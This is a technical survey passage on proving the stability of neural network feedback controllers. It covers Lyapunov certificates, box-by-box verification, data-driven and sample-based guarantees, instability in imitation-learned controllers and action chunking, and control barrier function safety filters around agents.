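In a deep network, the slopes for the later layers depend on how large their inputs can get. Yin and colleagues choose a range for the first layer's inputs, compute the range of its outputs, and add up the worst cases to get the range for the second layer's inputs. They repeat this for each layer through the last.

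### Why the certified region can be too small

The proof on the interval from −1 to 1 covers about half the true region of attraction. In this example, a wider interval can cover more of it. The lower slope falls as the interval grows and reaches 0.5 when the interval is −1.92 to 1.92, so the sector bound recovers almost the whole region.

A slightly larger network makes this impossible. Suppose the same controller has two units, u = −2 tanh(x) + tanh(x), which give the same commands as before. Each unit now has its own inequality, so the proof must cover the case where the first unit has its lowest slope, α, and the second has its highest, 1. This requires 2α − 1 > 0.5, which fails once the interval extends beyond about 1.03. The separate inequalities do not include the fact that both units receive the same input and so always have the same output.

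Real networks have many units whose contributions partly cancel, and the layer-by-layer ranges lose information in the same way. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) notes that matrix inequalities of this kind come "at the expense of introducing conservatism". The loop may therefore be stable even if the solver finds no solution. Yin and colleagues recover some of the lost information by adding constraints based on the limited slope of tanh between one time step and the next.

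The proof can also fail to hold for the real system if the model leaves something out. In the tanh loop, a delay of more than about 1.2 units of time makes the target unstable, but the calculation above would not reveal this. Yin and colleagues' second theorem covers time delays and unmodelled dynamics in the plant by using integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities on whole signals (passivity is one example). *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) uses such constraints to bound how far an uncertain system under network control can stray from a robust reference model, and applies the method to a robot arm and an Apollo lander.

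### Training the Lyapunov function with the controller

The matrix method searches for a quadratic V for a fixed network. But the designer usually controls the training too, and can train the controller and V together so that a proof exists. V can then be a second neural network, which fits regions that are not ellipsoids.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, do this in four steps:

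1. Propose a controller and a function V. Some conditions hold by construction: the controller gives the right command at the target, and V includes a term that is positive everywhere else.
2. Search for counterexamples. The program picks random states in a box around the target and moves each one in the direction that most increases the violation of Lyapunov's condition.
3. Add the counterexamples to the training data and adjust both networks to remove the violations. Repeat the search and the retraining until the search finds nothing.
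4. Verify the condition over the whole box with α,β-CROWN, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on the output of a network.

The search in step 2 is quick but can miss a counterexample, so only step 4 can prove stability. Earlier groups ran a slow, exact solver in every round. Yang and colleagues found that the quick search is enough to guide training, so the slow check is needed only at the end.

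Yang and colleagues also made the condition easier to prove. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, then certified the largest level set of V that fitted inside. V therefore had to fall even in corners of the box outside the certified region. Their condition requires only that, for each state in the box, either V is above a threshold ρ, or V falls and the next state is still in the box. In their simple two-dimensional example, the box is a square of area 4. The older method certifies a disc of area 3.14, and the new one certifies the whole square.

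Lu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases*, build more of the conditions into the formulas, so that training mainly has to make V decrease. This works only if the formulas guarantee those conditions. Their V includes the term k log(1 + (Σ(sᵢ − sᵢ*))²), where s is the state and s* the target, and they argue that this makes V zero only at the target. The term as printed does not ensure this, because deviations of +1 and −1 in two variables cancel in the sum.

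### Checking a region box by box

The tanh loop also shows how step 4 works. The task is to prove that

g(x) = 0.5x² − x tanh(x)

is negative for every x from 0.5 to 1.9. On this interval the slope of g never exceeds 0.8 in size. If r is the distance from the midpoint to either end, g can therefore be at most its value at the midpoint plus 0.8r.

For the whole interval, the midpoint value is −0.28 and r is 0.7, so the upper bound is +0.28, but the proof needs a negative bound. Splitting the interval in half gives bounds of 0.05 and 0.06, which are still positive. After another split, three of the four quarters have negative bounds. Splitting the last quarter once more completes the proof, with five pieces that cover every point in the interval, including those that were not evaluated.

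This procedure fails near the target. Because g is zero at the target, any slack in the bound makes the result positive, however small the pieces are. Most methods therefore leave out a small region around the target. Lu and colleagues warn that this omission can let a bad result pass, and with it a controller that doesn't stabilize the system. In the tanh loop, the sector proof covers the omitted region. It applies from −1 to 1, the five pieces cover 0.5 to 1.9, and the negative side follows by symmetry.

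In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) choose a level set of V as the region to leave out of the proof. They prove that every certified path enters this set in finite time and never leaves. The state's behavior inside the set remains unproved.

The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten pieces gives 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for twelve. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) reduces the number of boxes by also bounding how fast the slope changes. For a smooth function of n variables, making the tolerance 100 times tighter multiplies the worst-case number of boxes by 100ⁿ with only a bound on the slope, and by 10ⁿ with both bounds. These bounds are available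 because the networks are designed to have a limited slope, which also restricts what they can represent.

### What has been certified

The three groups report these verification times for networks they trained themselves. Wei and colleagues' times are for the check that V decreases, which is the slowest part.

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
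|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 33 s | 4 s | 0.7 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 39 s | 4 s | 1.9 s |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | – | 21 hours | 13 s |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane | 6 | 1.1 hours | 58 hours (weaker property) | 8 minutes |
| Quadrotor that senses its height by lidar | 8, including estimation errors | 8.9 hours | – | – |
| Robot arm with four joints | 8 | – | – | 9.5 hours |

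The columns are not directly comparable, because the groups certified different things. Yang and colleagues work in discrete time and the others in continuous time, where the check also involves the derivatives of V. Only Wei and colleagues allow for a disturbance that continues during the run, so they guarantee that the state ends up near the target and stays there.

The regions also differ greatly in size. For the cart and pole, Wei and colleagues certify 5.4 per cent of a box that extends 0.9 metres and 0.4 radians to either side of the target. With the two speeds included as dimensions, the certified region has a volume of about 0.5. Li and colleagues certify a volume of 306. If both groups used the same units, Li's region, which took 21 hours, is about 600 times as large as Wei's, which took 13 seconds.

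All three groups certify larger regions than older methods do. For the pendulum, Wei and colleagues' region fills 72 to 75 per cent of the box, compared with 23 per cent for a standard linear design. For the cart and pole, the volume of Li and colleagues' region is 330 times that of the best earlier result. Volume ratios exaggerate the improvement when there are several dimensions, since a factor of 330 in four dimensions is only about 4.3 in each direction.

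Li and colleagues get these regions by training V to approach 1 at the edge of the true region of attraction. The function they aim for is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫|x(t)|ᵖ dt),

where a and p are positive constants and the integral runs along the whole path from x. The integral is finite if the path converges fast enough and infinite if it never does, so W is below 1 inside the region and equal to 1 outside. During training, the program picks states on both sides of the current edge and enlarges the box to include the paths that converge. Random sampling would rarely help, because the final region for the cart and pole fills less than 1 per cent of the training box.

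Their experiments also show the difference between testing and proof. When they left out the counterexample stage, the cart-and-pole controller still passed the test on sampled paths in every training run, but it failed both formal verification and the search for counterexamples every time. Some of those failures probably concern V rather than the controller, since a path can converge even if V briefly rises along it. The sampled paths alone can't distinguish those failures from failures of the controller.

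Li and colleagues' proofs are weaker for systems with more than four state variables. For the six-variable quadrotor, they proved only that paths starting in a certain region never leave it. For a full quadrotor with twelve variables, they simulated more than a million paths and all converged, but a longer search still found states that violated the condition on V.

Mistakes in the software or the problem statement can also undermine these certificates. Yang and colleagues found that an earlier group's verification of a six-variable aircraft model had skipped parts of the box. Li and colleagues report that two earlier methods handle the command at the target incorrectly, so that the target is not a resting point of the loop. Such errors are hard to notice because a proof of millions of box calculations is too long for anyone to read.

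### When the plant is unknown

All these proofs use the plant's equations. A designer who trains a network in simulation and installs it on a real machine knows the controller exactly but the plant only approximately, which is the reverse of the situation with a human pilot.

Zhang, Coulson and Xu (2026), in *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, keep Yin and colleagues' matrix inequality but replace the plant's matrices with measurements. They assume a linear plant with n state variables and m inputs, and record n + m steps of its motion. For one state variable and one input, two steps give

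x(1) = a·x(0) + b·u(0) and x(2) = a·x(1) + b·u(1).

If the data are noise-free and the two equations are independent, the equations determine a and b, so the method certifies exactly what it would certify from a perfect model.

When the data are noisy, many plants could have produced them. Given a bound on the noise, a larger matrix inequality proves stability for all of these plants at once. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on a simulated, linearized pendulum controlled by a network with two layers of 32 units, using three steps of data spanning 0.06 seconds. The certified region had an area of 1.76 without noise and 1.42 with it, but the noise bound was strict, at about 0.0007 in radians and radians per second for each step. The example allows states over an area of 60, so either certified region covers at most 3 per cent of them.

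Independent equations can be hard to get. If the network were linear, with u = Kx, every step would give x(k+1) = (a + bK)x(k), and no amount of data could separate a from b. Every smooth network is almost linear near the target, so a loop that holds its target well produces poor data for this proof. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closed-loop data may not be rich enough and point out that a short experiment with chosen commands can supply the missing data. On an unstable plant, that experiment means briefly taking the controller out of the loop.

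### Changing the network during operation

A stability proof for one set of weights does not apply to another. Even if the loop is proven stable with each version of a network, switching between versions can make it unstable.

For example, suppose that two quantities, p and q, each halve at every step when left alone. Controller A adds 2q to p, and controller B adds 2p to q. Under A alone, q decays to zero and p follows. Under B alone, p decays first and q follows. But if the controllers alternate, starting with A at p = q = 1, q reaches 5.25 after one step of each and 23.6 after another round. Each controller makes one quantity large before it shrinks, and the switch comes while it is still large, so the next controller adds twice that value to the other quantity.

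Saccani, Furieri and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Stability-Preserving Online Adaptation of Neural Closed-loop Maps*, prevent this by limiting when an update may happen. They use the gain of a system, here a bound on the total size of its output relative to the total size of its input. Let γ_F be the gain of the plant, γ_M the gain of the new network and |x| the size of the state at the moment of the switch. The new network starts with an empty memory and treats the present state as a fresh disturbance. Until the next switch, that disturbance adds at most γ_F(γ_M + 1)|x| to the motion. The update may go ahead if

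γ_F(γ_M + 1)|x| ≤ rᵢ,

where rᵢ is a budget for the i-th update. The squares of all the budgets must have a finite sum, so that even infinitely many updates add only a finite amount of motion. The networks' gains must also stay below a common limit.

With a plant gain of 2 and a budget of 0.6, a new network can have a gain of up to 2 when the state has size 0.1. At size 0.3, no new network is allowed, and the old one stays in place. People seem to do the opposite, since in the detection experiments described earlier they kept their old control law until the error was unusually large.

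In one simulation, two robots had to pass through a narrow gap while the program tried to update their controller every tenth of a second. Over 50 runs, the average cost was 35.1 per cent lower than with a network trained in advance, and 40.3 per cent lower when sudden knocks disturbed the robots. The optimizer does not have to finish before an update, because stability depends only on the gain. The stability theorem does not rule out collisions. The robots avoid them because the cost function penalizes them.

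The theorem requires a plant that is already stable or has been stabilized by a simpler controller. It also requires an exact model, because the network's input is the difference between the measured state and the model's prediction. Saccani and colleagues leave inexact models to future work.

*Distributed Performance Boosting through Neural Control for Plug-and-Play Networks* (2026) considers a plant that changes as subsystems join or leave a larger network, so the designer has to renew the stability certificate. It gives two designs. The first needs information only about each subsystem and its neighbours. The second can certify more, but it uses a bound on the couplings of the whole network, which generally needs updating after each change.

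### How this compares with controllers in use

Wei and colleagues' largest example is a robot arm with eight state variables and a controller with 32 hidden units. The arm has to withstand a vertical force of up to 0.025 newtons, the weight of about 2.5 grams. By comparison, a real quadrotor has twelve state variables, and a humanoid robot with 25 joints has 62, counting an angle and a speed for each joint and twelve for the motion of the body.

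In Wei and colleagues' results, the time rises by a factor of 38 from four variables to six, and by a factor of 68 from six to eight. The results come from three different machines, so the trend is only a rough guide. If the time grew by a factor of 50 for every two added variables, the quadrotor would take nearly three years.

The matrix method has a different bottleneck, the size of the network. The side of its matrix is roughly the number of state variables plus the number of units, so extra states add little computation but large networks add a great deal. The method suits a small network controlling a complicated machine, provided that a linear model with bounded errors describes the machine well enough. The vision-language-action models that now control some robots have billions of weights and are too large for it.

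Most of the networks with a certificate were also trained with methods meant to make verification easier. Yang and colleagues penalize large weights, and Wei and colleagues limit the slope. A network trained only for performance may be stable even if these tools can't prove it.

The proof also assumes a plant model. Wei and colleagues stress that their method "does not certify stability for an unknown model". It tolerates model error within a stated bound, but the bound needs separate justification. If the bound holds with 95 per cent confidence, confidence in the certificate can be no higher.

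Stability is harder to prove when the controller relies on a camera. In Yang and colleagues' lidar example, the quadrotor flies over flat ground and measures the distance to it along six rays. A short formula gives each distance from the height and the tilt, so the verifier can include the sensor in the loop. Yang and colleagues leave images and point clouds to future work. Images are difficult partly because they have many pixels, but also because checking the condition for every state requires knowing which images each state can produce, under any lighting and with anything in view. No formula gives that, so the loop again has a part without an equation, even though the network is fully known.

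## Controllers known only from samples of their behaviour

All the proofs in the previous section need the network's weights. A company that rents out a robot controller over the internet may keep the weights secret, and a human controller has no weights. In both cases, an analyst can only run the loop and record what happens.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that each run fails to settle with an unknown probability p, independently of the others. The chance that N runs all settle is (1 − p)^N. If p were large enough to push this chance below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, so the analyst rules out those values. The remaining values satisfy (1 − p)^N ≥ 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) is never more than −p, this gives

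p ≤ ln 20 / N ≈ 3/N.

After 3,000 runs without a failure, the failure probability is therefore below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The 99 per cent bound is 4.6/N. A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the 95 per cent bound to 0.16 per cent.

The confidence level describes the test rather than the controller. If the failure probability p is above 0.1 per cent, fewer than one in 20 series of 3,000 runs will have no failures. A failure probability of 0.1 per cent may be too high in practice, since a robot that does 1,000 tasks a day would fail about once a day. To lower the bound to one in a million, the analyst needs three million runs without a failure.

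The calculation assumes that the tests start from the same distribution of states as real operation. In the first section's loop, dx/dt = −x + x³, tests that start between −0.9 and 0.9 never fail, but a gust that pushes x to 1.1 always causes a failure. If the starts are spread evenly between −1.001 and 1.001, about 0.1 per cent of runs fail, and there is still a 5 per cent chance that 3,000 runs include no failures. If no starting state is more than c times as likely in operation as in the tests, the bound becomes 3c/N.

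The agent also has to stay the same throughout the runs. At four minutes each, the length of Elkind's practice runs, 3,000 runs would take a person 200 hours, and the person would learn and tire during them. Runs by one person also aren't independent samples of people in general. If ten people are tested and none loses control, up to 26 per cent of the population could still lose control in the same test. When a supplier updates a model, the earlier runs apply only to the old version, and the count starts again.

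Finally, stability is a property of behaviour over all future time, and test runs cover only a finite part of it. Three thousand one-minute runs add up to 50 hours. If failures are equally likely at any moment, 50 hours without one is still consistent with a rate of up to about one failure every 17 hours. An oscillation that takes ten minutes to become visible could go unseen in every run.

### Learning a Lyapunov function from recordings

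The 3/N bound uses only one fact about each run, whether it settled. A recording also shows how the state moved, and Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, use this to learn a Lyapunov function V without knowing the equations. They start the system from n random states and record the full state along each path. A program then looks for a V that satisfies

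dV/dt + α(V) ≤ −γ

at every recorded point. Here α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 that sets how fast V must fall, and γ is a small safety margin. (The margin can't hold at the target itself, where the left side is zero.)

The 3/N bound does not apply directly, because the program chose V to fit these same recordings, and a flexible enough V can fit almost anything. Boffi and colleagues prove that the chance of V failing on a new path shrinks roughly as k/n, where k is the effective number of adjustable parameters in V, so a V with more parameters needs more recordings. They do not specify the constant in this bound, so in their robot experiment they tested V on new paths instead.

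In that experiment, a simulated four-legged robot received a random sideways push, and a hand-tuned controller returned it to standing. With 50,000 training paths and 10,000 separate test paths, the median upper bound on the failure rate was 1.11 per cent, at 99 per cent confidence. When the test paths had to come out of the 50,000, the bound was 1.99 per cent. A failure here means that V did not decrease as required at some step, which is different from the robot falling over.

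If all 10,000 test runs had ended with the robot standing, the pass-or-fail bound would have been 0.05 per cent. The learned V gives a weaker bound but has other uses. In a pendulum experiment, Boffi and colleagues used a learned V to build an adaptive controller that kept the pendulum near its target under disturbances of unknown size.

They also turn the statistical bound into a statement about nearly all states. If the set of bad starts has a small volume, every start not too close to the edge of the tested region has a good one nearby. If paths from neighbouring starts are also assumed to stay close together, V must fall everywhere except in a ball around the target. But this assumption is itself a form of stability. The ball also shrinks very slowly with more data. With p state variables, halving its radius takes about 4^p times as many paths, which is 16 times for two variables and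 17 million times for twelve.

The method also needs recordings of the loop's whole state, which for a person or a language model includes the agent's memory.

### When V falls almost everywhere

Shen (2025), in *Learning Stability Certificate for Robotics in Real-World Environments*, learns V from a robot's trajectories without access to its control algorithm, and allows some violations of the decrease condition because real data are noisy. The location of these violations matters a great deal. *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems* (Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues, 2018) describes a plant with two state variables, p and q. At each step p shrinks to 0.14 of its value and q grows by a factor of 1.35, so almost every path diverges. Yet the candidate V = p² + 0.0001q², which gives q very little weight, decreases for 99.4 per cent of starting directions. An analyst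 who checks single steps from 100 random states will more often than not see no violation.

Checking whole paths, as Boffi and colleagues do, would show within a few steps that this V fails. Kenanian and colleagues need only single steps because they assume that the system is linear with switching. At each step, one of m unknown matrices multiplies the state, and the analyst doesn't see which. An example is a control loop whose wireless link sometimes drops commands. In the previous section, two controllers that were each stable alone became unstable when they alternated, so the test has to cover every order of switching. The joint spectral radius is the largest long-run growth factor per step that any order can produce, and the system is stable exactly when it is below 1.

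Their test has four steps:

1. Choose N random states of length 1, and record one step from each. The length doesn't matter, because doubling a state doubles its successor.
2. Find the quadratic V = xᵀPx, and the smallest γ, for which √V grows by at most a factor of γ in every recorded step.
3. For the chosen confidence, compute the largest share ε of combinations of state and matrix that could break this rule. In the worst case, each bad state is bad for only one matrix, so with m equally likely matrices up to mε of the states may be bad.
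4. Cover the bad states by linearity. A state that is a weighted average of good states has a successor that is the same average of their successors, so it can't grow much faster than they do.

The last step gives a joint spectral radius of at most γ/δ, where δ is 1 if there are no bad states and smaller if there are more. In two dimensions,

δ = cos(90° × κ × share of bad states),

where κ measures how stretched the level curves of V are. For a circular V, κ is 1, so if 10 per cent of states are bad, δ is 0.988 and the bound rises by only 1.2 per cent. For the misleading V above, κ is 100. With γ = 1 the bound is then 1.64, which is above the true growth of 1.35 and gives no false assurance.

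Kenanian and colleagues tested their method on a system with four state variables and six matrices, whose true growth rate was 0.918. At 95 per cent confidence, they needed 5,820 samples to get a bound below 1, which indicates stability. About 500 samples were enough for a two-variable loop over a shared wireless channel. Across 10,000 random systems, the bound was correct in 99.2 per cent of cases, so the method is more cautious than its stated confidence. But the analyst has to know roughly how many matrices there are and how rarely each one occurs. A fault that appears once in 100,000 steps will probably be missing from 5,820 samples.

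Some stable switched systems have no single quadratic V that works for all their matrices, so *Data-driven stability analysis of switched linear systems with Sum of Squares guarantees* (2021) derives a broader class of guarantees. Kenanian and colleagues avoided estimating the matrices because that problem is computationally hard in general. *Direct vs. Indirect Data-Driven Control* (Vuille, Berger and Jungers, 2026) estimates them anyway, bounds the model's prediction errors statistically, and adds an allowance for those errors to the growth rate. On the paper's benchmark, this took less data and less computation than learning V directly, and with stronger noise it was the only approach that gave a useful guarantee. The evidence comes from one benchmark, but it suggests that an analyst who can fit a model of the right form should do so.

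Step 3 is an example of the scenario approach, which enforces a condition at random samples and bounds how often it can fail elsewhere. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, notes that such methods typically need independent samples from one distribution, and that their guarantees are probabilistic even if the system has no randomness. The bad states are also harder to deal with without linearity. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) applies the scenario approach to neural certificates for randomly disturbed systems. Its bound on the probability of reaching a target safely holds only if the certificate's conditions also hold on the small set where the samples don't rule out failure.

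### Copying a controller that works

Many robot controllers are first trained to copy an expert, which may be a person or a slower program. The expert controls the machine while a computer records each state and command, and a network learns to predict the command from the state. This is called imitation learning, or behaviour cloning when the training is ordinary prediction. Developers can measure the prediction error on recordings kept out of training, but a low error does not guarantee that the network will control the machine as the expert did.

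A learned controller can closely match an expert's recorded commands and still make the loop unstable. Let the plant be x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) and the expert u = −0.3x, so that x shrinks by 10 per cent per step. Suppose x never exceeds 0.01 in the recordings. A copy that has learned u = −0.1x has a command error of 0.2x, which is at most 0.002 on this data and smaller on average, because the expert drives x towards zero. With the copy in control, however, x grows by 10 per cent per step, and the command error grows in proportion. Starting from 0.01, x passes 1 within 50 steps.

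With enough noise-free data, a linear copy would learn this gain exactly. The plant is also unstable by itself, but Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that imitation can be unsafe even when the plant is stable.

In their setting, the learner gets n recordings of H steps each. It doesn't know the plant's equations and can't ask the expert for more. Plant and expert are smooth, and disturbances die away exponentially both with the expert in control and with no control at all. The copy has to be smooth too and respond only to the present state, and any randomness it adds must not depend on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues construct a family of such problems in which a learner can make the error on the expert's data small, but for at least one member of the family the extra cost in operation is at least a constant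 times

1.05^H × (the training error that a good learner can reach),

up to a cap. Over 100 steps the factor is 131, and over 200 steps it is about 17,000. The result holds however the learner uses the recordings. It is a worst case and does not predict what happens on a typical robot.

### Why a stable plant doesn't help

The proof uses two plants that look the same in the recordings. With their parameter set to ½, the plants are

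Plant 1: p′ = 1.5p + 0.75q + u₁ and q′ = −0.75p + u₂

Plant 2: p′ = −0.875p + 0.75q + u₁ and q′ = u₂,

where p′ and q′ are the values at the next step. Both settle without control. In plant 1, p would grow by itself, but it drives q negative, and q pulls it back.

In every recording p starts at zero. Both experts then use u₁ = −0.75q and u₂ = 0, which keeps p at zero and brings q to zero in one step. The recordings are identical, and they contain no information about how to respond when p isn't zero. Whatever the copy does there amounts to some gain a, so that u₁ = −0.75q + ap. Substituting this gives

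p′ = (1.5 + a)p in plant 1, and p′ = (a − 0.875)p in plant 2.

The two multipliers differ by 2.375, so at least one of them has a magnitude of 1.1875 or more, whatever a is. With a = 0, p grows by half at every step in plant 1. Copying the expert correctly cancels the influence of q that kept this plant stable. Sending no command would have been stable, but would not have imitated the expert.

In this linear version p would stay at zero, so the full proof adds a second region of states, where the right command is a complicated function that no learner can recover exactly from n samples. The remaining error pushes p away from zero, and the loop amplifies the deviation. A learner given the plant's dynamics could restrict its choice to copies that stabilize the plant. A copy with memory might also avoid the instability by using the plant's response to its first commands.

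If the plant may be unstable without control, no copy of the controller avoids this problem, even with memory, randomness or sudden jumps in its commands. For suitable plants with enough state variables, the factor is 2^H, again up to a cap.

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on their stable construction. As training went on, the prediction error on held-out recordings fell while the deviation in operation rose. Random commands led to smaller deviations than any learned controller did, because the effect of each command on the plant died out.

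### Blocks of commands and noisy demonstrations

Many robot developers already train networks to predict a block of future commands from one observation. The robot carries out the whole block before observing again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this practice, which control engineers usually distrust, prevents errors from growing exponentially if the plant is stable by itself and the blocks are long enough.

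For example, let the plant be x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t) and the copy u = −1.9x. If the copy observes every step, x is multiplied by 0.8 − 1.9 = −1.1 at each one, and the loop is unstable. Now suppose the copy plans several steps ahead using 1.4 for the plant's coefficient instead of 0.8. It predicts that each state will be −0.5 times the last, so from a starting value x₀ it plans the commands −1.9x₀, 0.95x₀, −0.475x₀ and so on. If the robot carries out four of these before the copy observes the state again, x ends up at about −0.1x₀. The loop is now stable because the planned commands shrink, their effect on the plant decays, and the mistaken feedback acts on an observed state only once every four steps.

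The theorem assumes that the planned commands fade in this way, which Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues list as a limitation. In a simulated tool-hanging task, where the robot's built-in position controller made the plant stable, carrying out slightly longer blocks of commands raised the success rate sharply. Predicting long blocks but carrying out only the first command did not bring the same benefit. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without this stability, using blocks made performance much worse.

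It's less clear that stability explains the success of blocks in general. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, injected small command errors in twelve manipulation tasks and measured whether they grew or shrank. States where the errors clearly shrank were rare, whether the robot finished its block or planned again. Some of the growth may be temporary, since an error in a stable plant can grow before it decays. In plant 1 above, a disturbance of p doubles over two steps before decaying. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives another explanation: later commands in a block rely on an observation made before the robot had drifted far from the recorded states. Developers should therefore test whether their plant is stable before relying on the theorem.

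The other remedy changes the recordings. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues add random noise to the expert's commands before they reach the plant, but record the commands without the noise. The noise pushes the plant off its usual path, and the recordings then show how the expert brings it back. In the two-plant example, noise in u₁ would make p nonzero, and the expert's next command would reveal the missing gain. The noise enters where the copy's errors will, so it produces the most data about the deviations that the loop amplifies most.

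When the training data mix noisy and clean runs, the squared deviation in operation provably grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. This bound requires the loop to be stable under the expert's control, but the plant need not be stable on its own. On HalfCheetah the method did about as well as methods that repeatedly go back to the expert for more data. Recording the noisy commands as if the expert had chosen them was catastrophic when the noise was large.

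The proof assumes that the plant is smooth, which excludes sudden contacts, and that the expert's control law stays fixed, whereas a human expert may change theirs in response to a jittery machine. Noise may also be unacceptable in delicate work.

### Evidence about the copy's own loop

A short calculation shows what is missing from the usual error figure. Let d be the distance between the copy's path and the expert's. Suppose that the expert's loop shrinks any deviation by a factor r per step, and that a command error of 1 moves the state by at most b. If the copy's command error is at most c on the expert's path and increases by at most η per unit of distance from it, then

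d(t+1) ≤ (r + bη)d(t) + bc.

If r + bη is below 1, a copy that starts on the expert's path never strays further from it than bc/(1 − r − bη). Stability depends on η, but the error on recorded data is evidence only about c. That error is also an average, so it can be small even when a few individual errors are large. In the linear example r was 0.9 and b was 1, so η had to be below 0.1, but the copy's was 0.2. A copy with η = 0.05 and c = 0.001 would stay within 0.02 of the expert's path.

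To estimate η, developers need the expert's commands at states away from the usual path, for example from noisy demonstrations held out of training. They can also put the copy in control, disturb the machine, and measure whether the deviation shrinks. These runs count towards the 3/N bound, but recordings of the expert don't. It is safer to do the first runs in simulation, but the bound then applies only to the simulated machine.

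## Safety filters and backup controllers around an unmodelled agent

A safety filter can check each of an agent's commands before it reaches the plant, even when the engineer cannot predict those commands. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

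*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with this rescue and describes two kinds of protective layer. A safety filter changes the agent's command just enough to keep the plant within limits. The other kind, which the F-16 carried, switches to a backup controller. Both need a model of the plant but not of the agent, so the same layer can work whether the agent is a person, a neural network or a language model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes such an architecture for a language model.

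### The barrier condition

Let h(x) be a function that is positive at safe states, zero on the edge of the safe set and negative outside it. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that, under mild smoothness conditions, a loop stays in the set exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every point on the edge. A filter that applied only this rule would do nothing until the state reached the edge and then have to stop it instantly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, used conditions that also apply inside the set. The common form is

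dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive rate constant. Multiplying by e^(αt) shows that e^(αt)h never decreases, so

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state, some available command satisfies the barrier condition. If h starts positive and every command applied satisfies this condition, h stays positive.

For a plant dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the rate dh/dt is ∇h·(f + gu), where ∇h lists the slopes of h in each state variable. This is linear in u, so finding the allowed command closest to the agent's is a simple optimization called a quadratic program:

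minimize |u − u_agent|², subject to ∇h·(f + gu) ≥ −αh.

Take the plant dx/dt = u with a limit at x = 1 and α = 2. Here h = 1 − x and dh/dt = −u, so the condition becomes

u ≤ 2(1 − x).

At x = 0.9, the filter cuts a command of 1 to 0.2 and leaves a command of 0.1 or −5 unchanged. If the agent keeps demanding full speed, x approaches 1 but never reaches it.

### Safe but not stable

If the state starts at x = 0 and the agent commands u = 0.5 cos t, the state follows x = 0.5 sin t. The cap never falls below 1, so the filter never acts. The loop is safe but oscillates for ever. If the agent always commands −1 instead, x goes to minus infinity and h ≥ 0 still holds.

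The safety filter enforces safety but not asymptotic stability, a distinction that *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) borrows from computer science. Safety means that bad things never happen, while asymptotic stability means that a good thing, reaching the target, eventually happens.

The filter can, however, keep an unstable loop within limits. An agent that commands −4 times the value x had half a second earlier makes this plant unstable, as the first section showed. With a second limit at x = −1, the swings grow until the filter caps them and then continue between the two limits. The filter is inactive near zero, so it cannot make the target stable.

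A designer who has a Lyapunov function V can add a second constraint to the safety filter, requiring V to decrease, and give the safety constraint priority when the two conflict. But the filter then overrides the agent whenever the agent isn't steering the system toward the target, so the filter does most of the controlling and there is less reason to have the agent.

### Unwanted resting points

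A filter can also stop a good agent from reaching its target. Suppose a robot moves in a plane with dx/dt = u₁ and dy/dt = u₂. Its target is the origin, and a round post of radius 1 is centred at (2, 0). The agent commands u₁ = −x and u₂ = −4y. Without the post, these commands would bring the robot to the target from any starting point.

At (3, 0), directly behind the post, the agent commands motion straight into the post. The filter cancels that motion and the robot stops. A small sideways nudge doesn't free the robot, because the agent corrects sideways errors four times as fast as it closes the remaining distance. If the robot meets the post within 48 degrees of this point, measured from the post's centre, it slides back to the point and gets stuck. If the two rates were equal, the slightest sideways nudge would send the robot round the post.

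*Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) shows that such traps can arise even with a linear plant and one convex obstacle. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the filter above can create these traps only on the edge of the safe set, and that changing α does not remove them. It also shows that filters can cause limit cycles, or paths that run off to infinity, when the agent alone would have stabilized the plant.

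Reis and colleagues modify the optimization to avoid unwanted equilibria on the edge of the safe set, and *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) offers a different modification. Mestres and colleagues show how to choose the filter's parameters so that trajectories stay bounded and, in two dimensions, limit cycles cannot occur. They also give an obstacle for which every stabilizing controller leaves a stable unwanted equilibrium. All these analyses use the control law that the filter modifies. If the agent has no known control law, an engineer can prove that the robot won't hit an obstacle but can't prove that it will get past it.

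### Weak brakes and wrong models

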